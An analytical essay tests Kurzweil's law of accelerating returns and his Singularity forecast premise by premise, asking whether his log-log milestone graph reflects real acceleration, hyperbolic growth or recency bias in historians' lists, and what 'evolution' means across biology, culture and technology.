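# Whether biological evolution, cultural change and technological development are one process

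## Kurzweil's claim and the objection to it

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) claims that every evolutionary process, whether it produces animals or machines, speeds up exponentially because each stage builds on the products of the one before. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He infers from it that technology will reach a "Singularity" around 2045, a period in which change comes so fast, and machine intelligence so far exceeds unaided human intelligence, that human life is irreversibly transformed. The objection is that biological evolution, cultural change and technological development work in different ways, and that the law leaves out people's decisions.

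Kurzweil noticed in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began to model how electronics, memory and communications were developing. He wanted to design products for the market that would exist when they were ready. During the 1990s he gathered more data and turned the models into a general theory, with a law that extends back to the origin of life.

### What the law states

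In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the law of accelerating returns as "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution", with technology as the continuation of biology. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a shorter piece he wrote for the website Edge, explains the acceleration by positive feedback, in which one stage of evolution produces more capable methods that bring about the next stage sooner. DNA gave living things a protected record of designs that had worked, from which further experiments could start. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago, settled the basic body plans, and organs such as the brain could then develop quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design.

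A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Kurzweil's example is a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Linear growth instead adds a fixed amount in each period. If the pads had spread over another 1 percent of the lake every few days, they would have taken most of a year to cover it.

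Such curves are hard to read on ordinary graph paper, which is why Kurzweil uses logarithmic scales. Equal distances on an ordinary axis add equal amounts (10, 20, 30), while equal distances on a logarithmic axis multiply (10, 100, 1,000). Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives a good case: the Internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and a decade later from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. On an ordinary axis the earlier rise disappears beside the later one. On a logarithmic axis they have the same height, because both are fourfold. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis counts ordinary years. (Kurzweil's best-known graph, of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, has logarithmic scales on both axes, and a straight line there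 has a different meaning.)

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning changes of basic technical approach, doubles every decade. By his estimate, the twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first century will achieve about as much as 20,000 years would at that pace. He argued that information technology improves faster still, doubling in power about every year, and that its growth rate itself rises because success attracts money. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005.

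No single technique can sustain exponential growth, and Kurzweil doesn't claim otherwise. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors, which were already selling in portable radios, then replaced them. The long exponential trend is a series of these S-curves, so it continues only if a new technique is ready when the old one levels off.

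### The six epochs

Kurzweil uses "indirection" to mean that evolution creates a capability and then works through it to reach the next stage. Evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and humans now use technology to produce better technology. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs on this principle, according to where information is stored.

| Epoch | Where information resides | What emerges from it |
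|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology that masters the methods of biology, human intelligence included |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | A mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
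| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | (no further epoch) |

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, so the last two rows are forecasts, listed alongside four rows of history.

Culture has no row of its own, but the milestones on Kurzweil's graph include spoken language, art, agriculture, writing and city-states. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of him, also quotes a passage in which he counts "cultural" processes as evolutionary, alongside molecular, biological and technological ones. So he holds that culture belongs to the one process. But his statement for Edge, which describes biology and technology each as an evolutionary process, does not say the same of culture.

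The main source of adaptation in biology is natural selection, the change in a population that occurs when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. Suppose that 10 beetles in a population of 100 are brown and the rest green, that offspring take their parent's colour, and that birds spot green beetles more easily. If each brown beetle leaves three surviving offspring and each green beetle leaves two, the brown share rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent in one generation and 20 percent in two, though neither the beetles nor the birds aim at this change.

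Kurzweil's law depends more on feedback than on this particular mechanism, and he explicitly acknowledges the role of inventors. He writes that variety in biology comes from mutations and changing environments, while in technology it comes from "human ingenuity combined with ever-changing market conditions". His brief 2005 summary of the milestone graph also describes biological evolution as leading to "human-directed development".

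### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the six epochs, places humanity in the fourth, and still expects the singularity in 2045. He states the law of accelerating returns more narrowly than before: information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version covers computing and related technologies but not evolutionary processes in general, although the first chapter still describes technology as "another source of evolution". He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite, a point he had already made in 2005.

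In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that computing power was doubling roughly every year and that the rate of doubling was itself increasing. In his 2024 book, he puts the doubling time for price-performance at about sixteen months and reports that a dollar buys around 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did in 2005. Eighteen annual doublings would have multiplied it by about 262,000. An 11,200-fold gain is enormous, and the two books may not measure quite the same thing, but the doubling time has become longer, while readers of the 2005 book had reason to expect it to become shorter.

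### The argument in four premises

Put as a list, the argument runs like this:

1. Biological, cultural and technological change are one kind of process, which builds on its own products.
2. Any process of that kind speeds up.
3. The historical record, with the milestones of life and of technology on one graph, shows the speeding up.
4. Its continuation does not depend on what anyone chooses.

Therefore technology will go on accelerating until it reaches the Singularity.

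Kurzweil makes the first three claims almost word for word. He describes technological evolution as an outgrowth and a continuation of biological evolution, calls exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process", and says the milestones fall on a reasonably straight line.

Premise 4 takes more reconstruction than the others. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that we can "confidently predict" the continued growth of computation, and that progress will eventually "literally get out of our control". *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press profile from the same year, described the pace of change in his forthcoming book as "unstoppable". He also says his first book, from 1989, presented a future headed "inevitably" towards machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. Yet in the same 2001 essay he calls every point on his curves "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds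 it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce such smooth trends.

A charitable reading is that people's choices affect each invention but cancel out in the total. Similarly, an insurer can forecast next year's fire claims without forecasting any particular fire, because fires are mostly independent of one another. The forecast fails when one disaster strikes a whole city. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether the choices behind technology are independent, or whether some of them, such as going to war, passing a law or ending a large public programme, push a whole field in one direction at once.

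Kurzweil's own warnings somewhat weaken the premise. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity will also amplify people's destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". In 2024 he wrote that a good outcome depends on meeting scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that if humanity fails, its survival is in question. He means this as a condition for the change to go well. But people could not go on building computers if humanity died out, so even on his view the acceleration depends on people avoiding certain choices.

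### The objection, premise by premise

The complaint that Kurzweil treats different processes as one is an objection to premise 1, and much of the support for his forecast depends on that premise. Biology supplies nearly all the years on his graph, and the length of that record makes the coming decades look like a small extension of an established trend. If cells and microchips change by unrelated mechanisms, billions of years of biological evolution are poor evidence about microchips, and the forecast has to rest on the much shorter record of technology. Kurzweil would then need separate evidence in each domain that such processes speed up.

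*Machines of Loving Grace* comes close to this complaint when it says that evolution has no goal. Inventors do have goals, and a list that runs from cells through primates to the personal computer makes biological evolution look as purposeful as technology. Kurzweil could reply that his claim requires only the feedback to be common to both, since he grants that variety arises differently in each. The critic therefore has to show that the differences affect the pace of change, which is harder than showing that they exist.

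Premise 4 wrongly neglects human choice. The clearest critic on this point is the historian Michael Bess, whose book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015) is about the biotechnological enhancement of human beings. In *Appendix L* of the book's online supplement, Bess places Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin among those who see history as an orderly process with its end built in, like an acorn growing into an oak. Bess argues that nobody can test this view, because the test would require a standpoint outside history. He adds that Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and concludes that people have no fixed destiny, only "lots of hard choices and challenges".

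The charge of untestability fits the sixth epoch, which Kurzweil calls the "ultimate destiny" of the universe, better than it fits his nearer forecasts, which give dates and quantities. The example of 1962 is a stronger objection, because a few decisions by two governments could have ended the trend, and averaging over millions of inventors would not have restored it. Bess does not deny that change is speeding up. In his own summary of the book, he describes society as advancing towards enhancement "at an accelerating pace", expects some dangers to justify bans on particular kinds of enhancement, and lists the human power to steer innovation among his topics. A reader can accept much of what Kurzweil claims about speed and still reject premise 4.

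Sarosiek (2025) reviews the 2024 book in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* and finds that it is too idealistic and neglects ethical, social and existential dilemmas. This criticism concerns whether the future Kurzweil describes would be good and what problems technology can solve, so it would hold even if all four premises were true.

Premise 2, that such processes speed up, faces a different objection. Bess starts from Kurzweil's statement that after 2000 the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven, and keeps halving the interval. By the fifteenth step, some 27 years on, all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours. This absurd result doesn't follow from Kurzweil's rule. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, then after 28 years it is about seven times its level in 2000,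 and a twentieth century's worth of change takes between two and three years. Intervals that halve at every step imply hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's "fourteen, then seven" makes the mistake easy to make. He also says that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would shorten the two or three years somewhat, but the forecast for 2028 is startling even without that.

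Bess's other example, a nuclear chain reaction, is stronger. The reaction doubles many times and then stops because it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the same point with Kurzweil's own lily pads, which cannot cover more than the whole lake, and adds the example of transport. The top speed of human travel rose exponentially through the nineteenth century and well into the twentieth, from horses to steam trains, cars, aircraft and rockets, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on 26 May 1969. Nobody went faster for more than fifty years. The chapter attributes the halt to the lack of any breakthrough that would have made higher speeds affordable and, arguably, to politics, so the case counts against both premise 2 and premise 4 without clearly separating them. Kurzweil's answer is the chain of S-curves, in which particular techniques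 reach their limits but technology as a whole won't reach the limits of matter and energy for a couple of centuries.

*Machines of Loving Grace* also challenges premise 3, the record itself, by objecting to the choice of milestones. Most of the biological ones lie on the line of descent that leads to humans, and the technological ones omit gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so a list drawn up from memory will include more recent events whether or not anything has sped up. Kurzweil anticipated the complaint in 2005 and combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which show much the same trend. Their agreement answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but it is a weaker answer to the point about memory,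 because the compilers of all fifteen were looking back from the present.

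## What the graph plots and what its straight line shows

The third premise, that the record shows a speeding up, rests mainly on one graph, "Countdown to Singularity", in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, from billions of years on the left to a few decades on the right. The vertical axis shows the number of years from that milestone to the next. It is a log-log plot, meaning both scales are logarithmic, with a factor of ten between one mark and the next.

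Kurzweil labels about twenty points. The origin of life is at the top left, two billion years before the first complex cells. The Cambrian explosion, reptiles, mammals and primates follow, then several human ancestors, agriculture, writing, printing, the industrial revolution and the computer. The personal computer comes last, at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The Web has no point because a milestone's gap can't be plotted until another milestone follows it. The points fall close to a straight line.

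A low point means only that the next event on the list came soon afterwards. Neither axis measures how much a milestone changed the world, so anyone who reads shorter gaps as faster change is assuming that the milestones matter about equally. On that assumption, the step from the personal computer to the Web mattered about as much as the step from the first life to complex cells.

The nesting of the biological labels would also shorten the gaps, whatever had happened in nature. Seven of the labels name successively narrower groups: the class Mammalia, the primates, the superfamily Hominoidea (the apes), the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before it, so it cannot be older. A list that starts with all mammals and narrows to one living subspecies has to close in on the present. A list that narrowed from mammals to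 carnivores, the cat family and the domestic cat would do the same, and it would not be evidence that evolution was speeding up.

### Fifteen lists and one collector

Kurzweil answered the charge of cherry-picking his events by plotting fifteen lists of events together. Their points form a thicker band with the same slope, and he concludes that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". How much this proves depends on how independent the lists are of one another.

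The physicist Theodore Modis had already gathered fourteen of the fifteen lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), and the other is a later list of his own. He wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the Big Bang, and he went on to forecast that its growth would slow down. His first attempt used twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. When critics objected that the choice might be biased, he looked for lists that other people had made.

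Modis found twelve lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer. He then added his own, which he writes was influenced to some extent by the other twelve and was needed because they neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's reached that far, with a single entry for the present day. The steepest part of human history on the merged graph therefore depends largely on Modis's own choices.

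Two of the lists also come from the same volume of papers, from a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles. Modis supplied the dates for Boyer's list and converted Sagan's and the museum's entries into exact numbers. Three lists cover only primates and early humans, and together they contribute some sixty dates, about a fifth of the total, all from the last 60 million years. One of the three is a series of fossil species from *Ardipithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. The fourteenth list, by Richard Coren, counts the ages of printing and digital computing from the year 2140 instead of from the present. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the most significant milestones in the history of the universe, but Modis treated the other lists as if their compilers had the same purpose.

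Modis then merged the thirteen lists into one set of 302 dates. He sorted the dates into bins that grow wider, on a logarithmic scale, the further back they reach, and chose the widths so that each bin contained one cluster. The peak of each of the twenty-eight clusters became a "canonical milestone". Kurzweil presents this as a way of removing noise from the lists, and the canonical milestones do fall on a cleaner line.

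But the procedure helps to produce that line. The bins widen logarithmically and each supplies one milestone, so the milestones fall at roughly even distances on a logarithmic scale. Each bin counts once, whether its dates came from a dozen compilers or, as for the last hundred years, from Modis alone. Modis says that the choice of bins was not arbitrary, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales with bins of various sizes. Still, he built logarithmic spacing into the merged series, so it cannot serve as a separate check on the line.

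Modis also found that important events arrived at a fairly constant rate from about 800 million to about 20 million years ago, which fits badly with a smooth acceleration. That period covers most of the history of animals and includes the Cambrian explosion, the first land plants, the dinosaurs, the first flowers and the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The gaps between events begin to shrink again with the apes and the human line.

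### Why the line is straight

A little algebra shows what a straight line on such a graph means. Suppose that each milestone has a fixed fraction *r* of the age of the one before. If *r* is one half, the ages might run 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years. The gap after each milestone is its own age minus the next one's age, so the gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years. In general:

gap = (1 − *r*) × age

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on logarithmic scales the equation becomes log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − *r*). This is a straight line on which the gap falls tenfold whenever the age does.

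The rate of change, in milestones per year, is one divided by the gap. If *t* is the date of a milestone and *T* is the date from which the graph counts ages, then the age is *T* − *t*, and

rate = *C* / (*T* − *t*), where *C* = 1 / (1 − *r*).

This is hyperbolic growth. The rate doubles each time half of the remaining time passes, and reaches infinity at *T*. On Kurzweil's graph *T* is the present, because he measures every age from the present.

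Under exponential growth, the gaps between milestones would halve in equal periods of time, but Kurzweil's own figures fit this pattern badly. Between the origin of life, about 4 billion years ago, and the personal computer, the gap fell from 2 billion years to 14, which takes about 27 halvings. If these were evenly spaced, there would be one every 150 million years. At that pace, the gap would already have shrunk to about 19 years when the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, but on the graph the milestones of that time are still millions of years apart.

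Kurzweil's claim that the rate for technology now doubles every decade fits the graph no better. If the rate doubled every decade, a gap of 14 years in the 1970s would imply gaps of about 14,000 years in the 1870s. On the graph, only a few decades separate the telephone from the computer.

Kurzweil printed a second version of "Countdown to Singularity" that shows the trend is not exponential. It keeps the logarithmic vertical scale but uses ordinary years along the bottom, so an exponential would appear as a straight line. Instead, almost all the later points pile up against the right-hand edge and drop nearly vertically. He comments that this version shows the acceleration more dramatically. A few pages later he explains what a mathematical singularity is using the curve *y* = 1/*x*, the hyperbola that his milestones follow, but he does not connect the two. He insists that growth rates will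 remain finite, which is true of exponential growth but not of hyperbolic growth.

### A perfect line without any history

The same algebra can produce the graph without historical data, using 21 dates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 billion years ago to 10 years ago. The ages span a factor of 400 million, so each of the twenty steps divides the age by about 2.7. The gap between each date and the next is then about 63 percent of the earlier date's age, and the line is perfectly straight. The table gives every second date, with the nearest of the canonical milestones that Modis derived.

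| Evenly spaced date (years ago) | Years to the next of the 21 dates | Nearest canonical milestone (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.5 billion | Life on Earth (4 billion) |
| 552 million | 347 million | Cambrian explosion, land plants (430 million) |
| 76 million | 48 million | First primates, asteroid collision (55 million) |
| 10.5 million | 6.6 million | First orangutan (16.5 million) |
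| 1.4 million | 910,000 | First stone tools (2.2 million) |
| 200,000 | 126,000 | Differentiation of human DNA types (200,000) |
| 27,600 | 17,300 | Rock art (35,800) |
| 3,800 | 2,400 | Wheel, writing (4,900) |
| 525 | 330 | Renaissance, printing press (539) |
| 73 | 46 | Modern physics, electricity (100) |
| 10 | (none) | Internet, human genome (5) |

Each date is within a factor of two of a milestone. This closeness needs no explanation, because there are so many milestones to choose from that something notable will lie near any date. The problem with the graph is that a person who wants one event for each step of a logarithmic scale can always find one.

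By contrast, dates spaced evenly in ordinary time produce a flat line, because every gap is the same length. Twenty-one such dates over the same range would be 200 million years apart. Sagan's list contains stretches like this. His "Cosmic Calendar" compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that a day lasts about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. In the version that Modis used, fifteen consecutive entries, from the first worms to the early relatives of apes, are about 40 million years apart. Ten more, from the first Egyptian dynasties to the Renaissance, are about 480 years apart. Modis complains that Sagan seems to have filled the calendar unit by unit. The acceleration disappears where entries are one calendar unit apart, and returns where Sagan moves from days to smaller units.

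The slope of the line also changes little with the choice of milestones. The gap between two past milestones cannot be longer than the age of the earlier one, so no point can lie above the diagonal. The points do not easily fall far below it either. A compiler who chooses one event for every tenfold step in age gets gaps of 90 percent of the age, and one who chooses ten events per step, evenly spaced on the graph, gets gaps of about 21 percent. Although the second compiler lists ten times as many milestones, the two lines are parallel and only about two-thirds of a tenfold step apart, on a graph that spans eight or more such steps. This is why fifteen lists can agree so well on the line while agreeing much less on the events.

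### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

If the line describes how fast things happen, it should hold for recent years as well as distant ones. The American blogger Kevin Drum tested this in 2005 in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. He accepted most of Kurzweil's thesis, including the arrival of intelligent machines, but pointed out that the graph stops about thirty years before the book's publication. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

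The ratio of 2.7 gives a similar result. It implies about six new milestones between thirty years ago and one month ago, each as important as the personal computer, with four of them in the last nineteen months. Drum asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still forty years off.

Kurzweil replied in an email that Washington Monthly printed. He wrote that it is not valid to extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot run into the future, and that the plot was meant only to show that a phenomenon had accelerated in the past. In his view, a forecaster should show an exponential trend on a linear time axis and check that the trend will not run into a limit. He said he had done this with another chart, which shows how long the public took to adopt technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone.

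He is right about the axis. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the present lies infinitely far to the right and the future cannot be plotted. But Drum was making an ordinary check of a trend against new data. He extended the line over thirty years that had already passed, and the inventions it predicted were missing.

The reply also makes the graph less useful. If the graph cannot support a forecast, the forecast rests on charts of telephones and computers, which cover about a century and include no biology. The billions of years before that show at most that change was once slower, so they can't be used to predict its pace in the coming decades.

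### Near from any date

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, took Drum's result further. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post he republished after twenty years, he argues that the graph would have pointed to "now" whenever anyone had drawn it, and he calls the Singularity a mirage that moves with the observer. Benjamin Franklin could have made such a graph in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was upon him, and so could someone at the invention of radio or the founding of the first cities. Franklin had in fact died in 1790, but the example works for anyone alive in 1800.

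Kelly's argument works for graphs that count ages from the present, because infinity lies at age zero, which is always today. But he goes too far when he says that any function will show a singularity there, since evenly spaced dates produce a flat line, which has none. He also describes a straight line on a log-log graph as exponential growth, as Kurzweil mistakenly does.

Kelly's post includes a second argument, this one about exponential curves. Philip Winston redrew one several times on ordinary scales, extending it by ten years each time. The part that had looked vertical in one drawing looked almost flat in the next, because the vertical scale had to shrink to fit the new values. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, and the place where it seems to take off depends on where the drawing stops. It therefore has no knee, so Kurzweil cannot mark out the early twenty-first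 century as special by writing that technology is beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable.

Kelly's mirage argument would not apply to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. If change will become infinitely fast in, say, 2040, then that date was 240 years away in 1800 and is much closer now, so someone who drew the graph in 1800 would not have seen a straight line.

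### How memory could draw the line

People's better memory for recent events is enough to produce the straight line. Suppose the number of events a compiler can recall from any year is inversely proportional to how long ago that year was. The compiler then lists as many events between 10 and 100 years ago as between 100 and 1,000, or between 100 million and a billion, and the log-log plot is a straight line.

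In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Adam Becker illustrates this with a game invented by the critic Chuck Klosterman. Working backwards, players name one real person from each century without looking anything up. The twentieth and nineteenth centuries are easy, the seventeenth is harder, and few players get beyond the fifteenth without special knowledge. They can still name Cleopatra or Confucius, but nobody from many of the centuries in between. Becker calls this a logarithmic view of history and suspects that Kurzweil has mistaken it for an exponential trend in the world. In his caption, he describes the graph as a linear countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. This is apt because, when every gap between events is a similar fraction of their age, the vertical axis mostly repeats the horizontal one.

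Becker is less convincing when he says that the milestones missing from Kurzweil's list, among them the railway, the telegraph and the periodic table, do not fit the pattern. Adding these three nineteenth-century milestones would cut some gaps from several decades to one or two, which would lower those points on the graph by less than a factor of ten. The points would be more scattered, but their overall slope would stay the same. The omissions do matter, because they show how much freedom a compiler has in choosing which events to include.

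Older events are less well remembered and also harder to date. In the lists Modis collected, the dates for the first multicellular life range from 700 million to a billion years ago. Any geologist would see two turning points a thousand years apart at that time as a single event, while two that were ten years apart in the twentieth century are easy to distinguish. Even careful compilers with no bias towards their own age would therefore find short gaps only in the recent past.

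In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raises the same doubt about a pattern he found himself. He observed that the interval between breakthroughs in computing seems to halve each time. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer two centuries later. The theory of Gödel and Turing and the first working programmable machines came about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed about half a century later, in 1990. The next interval should be 25 years, then twelve and a half, and so on. These remaining intervals add up to 50 years, so they converge in 2040, the end of the 2030 to 2040 range he gives.

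Schmidhuber extends the pattern to 40,000 years of human history, then asks whether it is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. He leaves out the transistor and the microchip as fairly predictable progress, so his list has no milestones in the half-century before the Web. Modis counts the transistor as part of a milestone, and adding it to Schmidhuber's list makes the intervals halve less neatly.

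### Korotayev's case for a real hyperbola

The best evidence on the other side comes from Andrey Korotayev, who criticizes Kurzweil but thinks the pattern is real. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he took the canonical milestones and replaced each gap between them with its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year. He then fitted a hyperbola to these rates, estimating the date at which it becomes infinite as part of the fit. He did the same for a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, and compared both results with a curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted in 1960 to world population. In the table, *t* is the calendar year, and R² is the share of the variation that an equation accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

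| Series | Equation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones per year, canonical series | 2.054 / (2029 − *t*) | 0.9989 |
| Milestones per year, Panov's series | 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)^1.01 | 0.9991 |
| World population in millions, 1000 to 1970 | 215,000 / (2027 − *t*) | 0.996 |

With the constant in the equations rounded to 2, the canonical series gives one milestone per century around 1829, when 200 years remained until 2029, and one per thousand years around the year 29, when 2,000 remained.

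Korotayev puts great weight on the independence of the two lists. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources, while Panov worked in Moscow, mostly from Russian ones, and they had no reference in common. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev says he distrusted such lists at first and still has many complaints about their events and dates, but the near-identical equations persuaded him that a simple law governs the pace of change over four billion years. He takes the singular date as a sign that the acceleration gives way to a slowdown around then, and does not expect an explosion.

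The fits show that the pattern in the milestones is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil claimed. They are much weaker evidence that the pattern exists in the world and not only in the lists. R² compares the scatter of the points with their total range, which here is a factor of about a hundred million. In the canonical series, the gaps vary from about 34 to 75 percent of the time left until 2029, a large spread by most standards, but one that hardly affects R². The evenly spaced dates, which aren't based on historical events, would have an R² of exactly 1 if counted from the present.

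The agreement between Panov and Modis, who chose different events, is also weak evidence of a real acceleration. A real acceleration might show up in any good sample of events, but different events should also give the same line if the line comes from spacing. Panov found that each phase in his series was shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67, and wondered whether its closeness to *e* (about 2.718) had a deeper meaning. Anyone who spreads twenty events over four billion years, and puts the last a decade or so before the end point, will get a factor near 2.7 or 2.8.

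The singular dates are less secure than they look because they depend on the last few milestones. Adding 29 years to an age of 5,000 years or more changes almost nothing. Korotayev's equation, applied to one gap at a time, gives 2032 from the gap between the industrial revolution and modern physics, 2003 from the next gap, and 2042 from the gap between the transistor and the Internet. These milestones come from the period for which Modis relied mainly on his own list. Panov used a different method on his series and got 2004.

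World population is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which events historians find memorable, though the early figures are estimates. Von Foerster and his colleagues found that population from the year 1 to 1958 followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on 13 November 2026. So at least one important quantity in human history did grow faster than exponentially for many centuries. Population stopped following the curve in the early 1970s. The population figures also don't cover the billions of years before humans, so the milestones from that period have no such support.

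Korotayev tries to connect population growth to Panov's transitions by citing calculations by Alexey Fomin, in which population grows about 2.5 to 2.8 times from one transition to the next. The phases between transitions shorten by much the same factor. The two factors have to be equal if population follows a hyperbola towards 2027 and the transitions are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before about the same date. The match is therefore no further evidence that population growth caused the transitions or that the transitions caused population growth.

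### The view from 1750

The two explanations share an equation, rate = *C* / (*T* − *t*), and differ only in what *T* is. *T* is a fixed date, such as 2029, if the acceleration is real, and the year the compiler lives in if the acceleration comes from how people remember and record events. Today those two dates are so close that the graph looks much the same either way. For a compiler living in 1750, they would be far apart and the graphs would differ.

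Suppose that Korotayev's equation is true and that an observer in 1750 knows which events matter. For the distant past, the observer's graph would look like Kurzweil's, because 279 years make almost no difference to an age of millions of years. Closer to 1750, the line would level off, because the gap could not fall below about 136 years. A milestone from 1740, for example, had 289 years left until 2029, and the equation gives it a gap of 141 years. If selection by recency is at work instead, the line would stay straight. A milestone ten years old would have a gap of about five years, and the observer would list several turning points from the previous few decades.

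We cannot decide between these by cutting off a modern list at 1750. The canonical series has no milestone between the Renaissance, in about 1461, and the industrial revolution, in about 1775. Measured from 1750, that gap of 314 years is well above the roughly 141 years that a straight line would give, so the line bends. But it would bend in any case, because someone who remembers the past logarithmically from the year 2000 also leaves the centuries before 1750 nearly empty. The test needs lists that people made at the time, taken from eighteenth-century chronicles and universal histories. Newtonian physics is missing from Kurzweil's graph, as Becker complained, and a compiler in 1750 would hardly have left it out.

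A bend in the old lists would be good evidence for a real acceleration towards a later date, since recency alone could not produce it. A straight line would show that compilers produce one whenever they write, so the straightness of Kurzweil's line would prove nothing. Change might still have sped up, but the evidence would have to come from measured quantities, such as population. Neither Modis nor Korotayev carries out this test.

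In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate the date of a singularity in human history, which is the closest thing to an early test that Korotayev mentions. One version of the calculation gave 1921, twelve years later, which is roughly what we would expect if the mirage argument is right. The other version gave 2025.

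## What "evolution" means in each case

If the milestone graph can't support a forecast, Kurzweil's argument depends more on its first premise, that biological, cultural and technological change are one kind of process. He calls this kind of process "evolution", but the word has at least four senses, and a process can fit one without fitting the others.

In its loosest sense, "evolution" means any change over time, as when astronomers write about the evolution of a star. A narrower sense is the growth of order or complexity. In 1857, two years before *On the Origin of Species*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer published *Progress: Its Law and Cause*. Birkbeck, University of London, describes it as the first clear statement of his evolutionary views. Spencer took the growth of an embryo, from simple tissue to a complex body, as the pattern of all progress. In a passage that Fordham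 University reprints, he applies this pattern to the Earth, living things, government, manufactures, commerce, language and art. Kurzweil's law resembles Spencer's but adds a claim about speed.

Darwin's phrase was "descent with modification", meaning that later forms derive from earlier ones and differ from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the change in the meaning of "evolution" to the 1860s. According to Gayon's *History of Evolution Theories*, Darwin's readers soon used the word for descent with modification, and Darwin adopted it in the last edition of the *Origin*. In its strictest sense, "evolution" means change by variation, inheritance and selection, which is Darwin's explanation of descent with modification. Descent won wide acceptance within a few decades, while the argument about natural selection went on.

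### Lewontin's three conditions

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to a short list, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, states them, the conditions are:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
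2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a clearer version from 1985, whose inheritance condition is that offspring resemble their parents. It recommends reading this version as a conditional statement. If a trait meets the conditions, we should expect it to evolve, but the list doesn't specify which traits actually meet them.

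None of the conditions requires genes. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve in the same way if the resemblance came from culture. The individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. His example is two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and they start in equal numbers. After an hour the fast strain has multiplied by eight and the slow one by four, so two thirds of the bacteria are fast. After ten hours the fast strain outnumbers the slow one by 1,024 to 1. The population has changed greatly, although its members still divide at the same rates as their ancestors.

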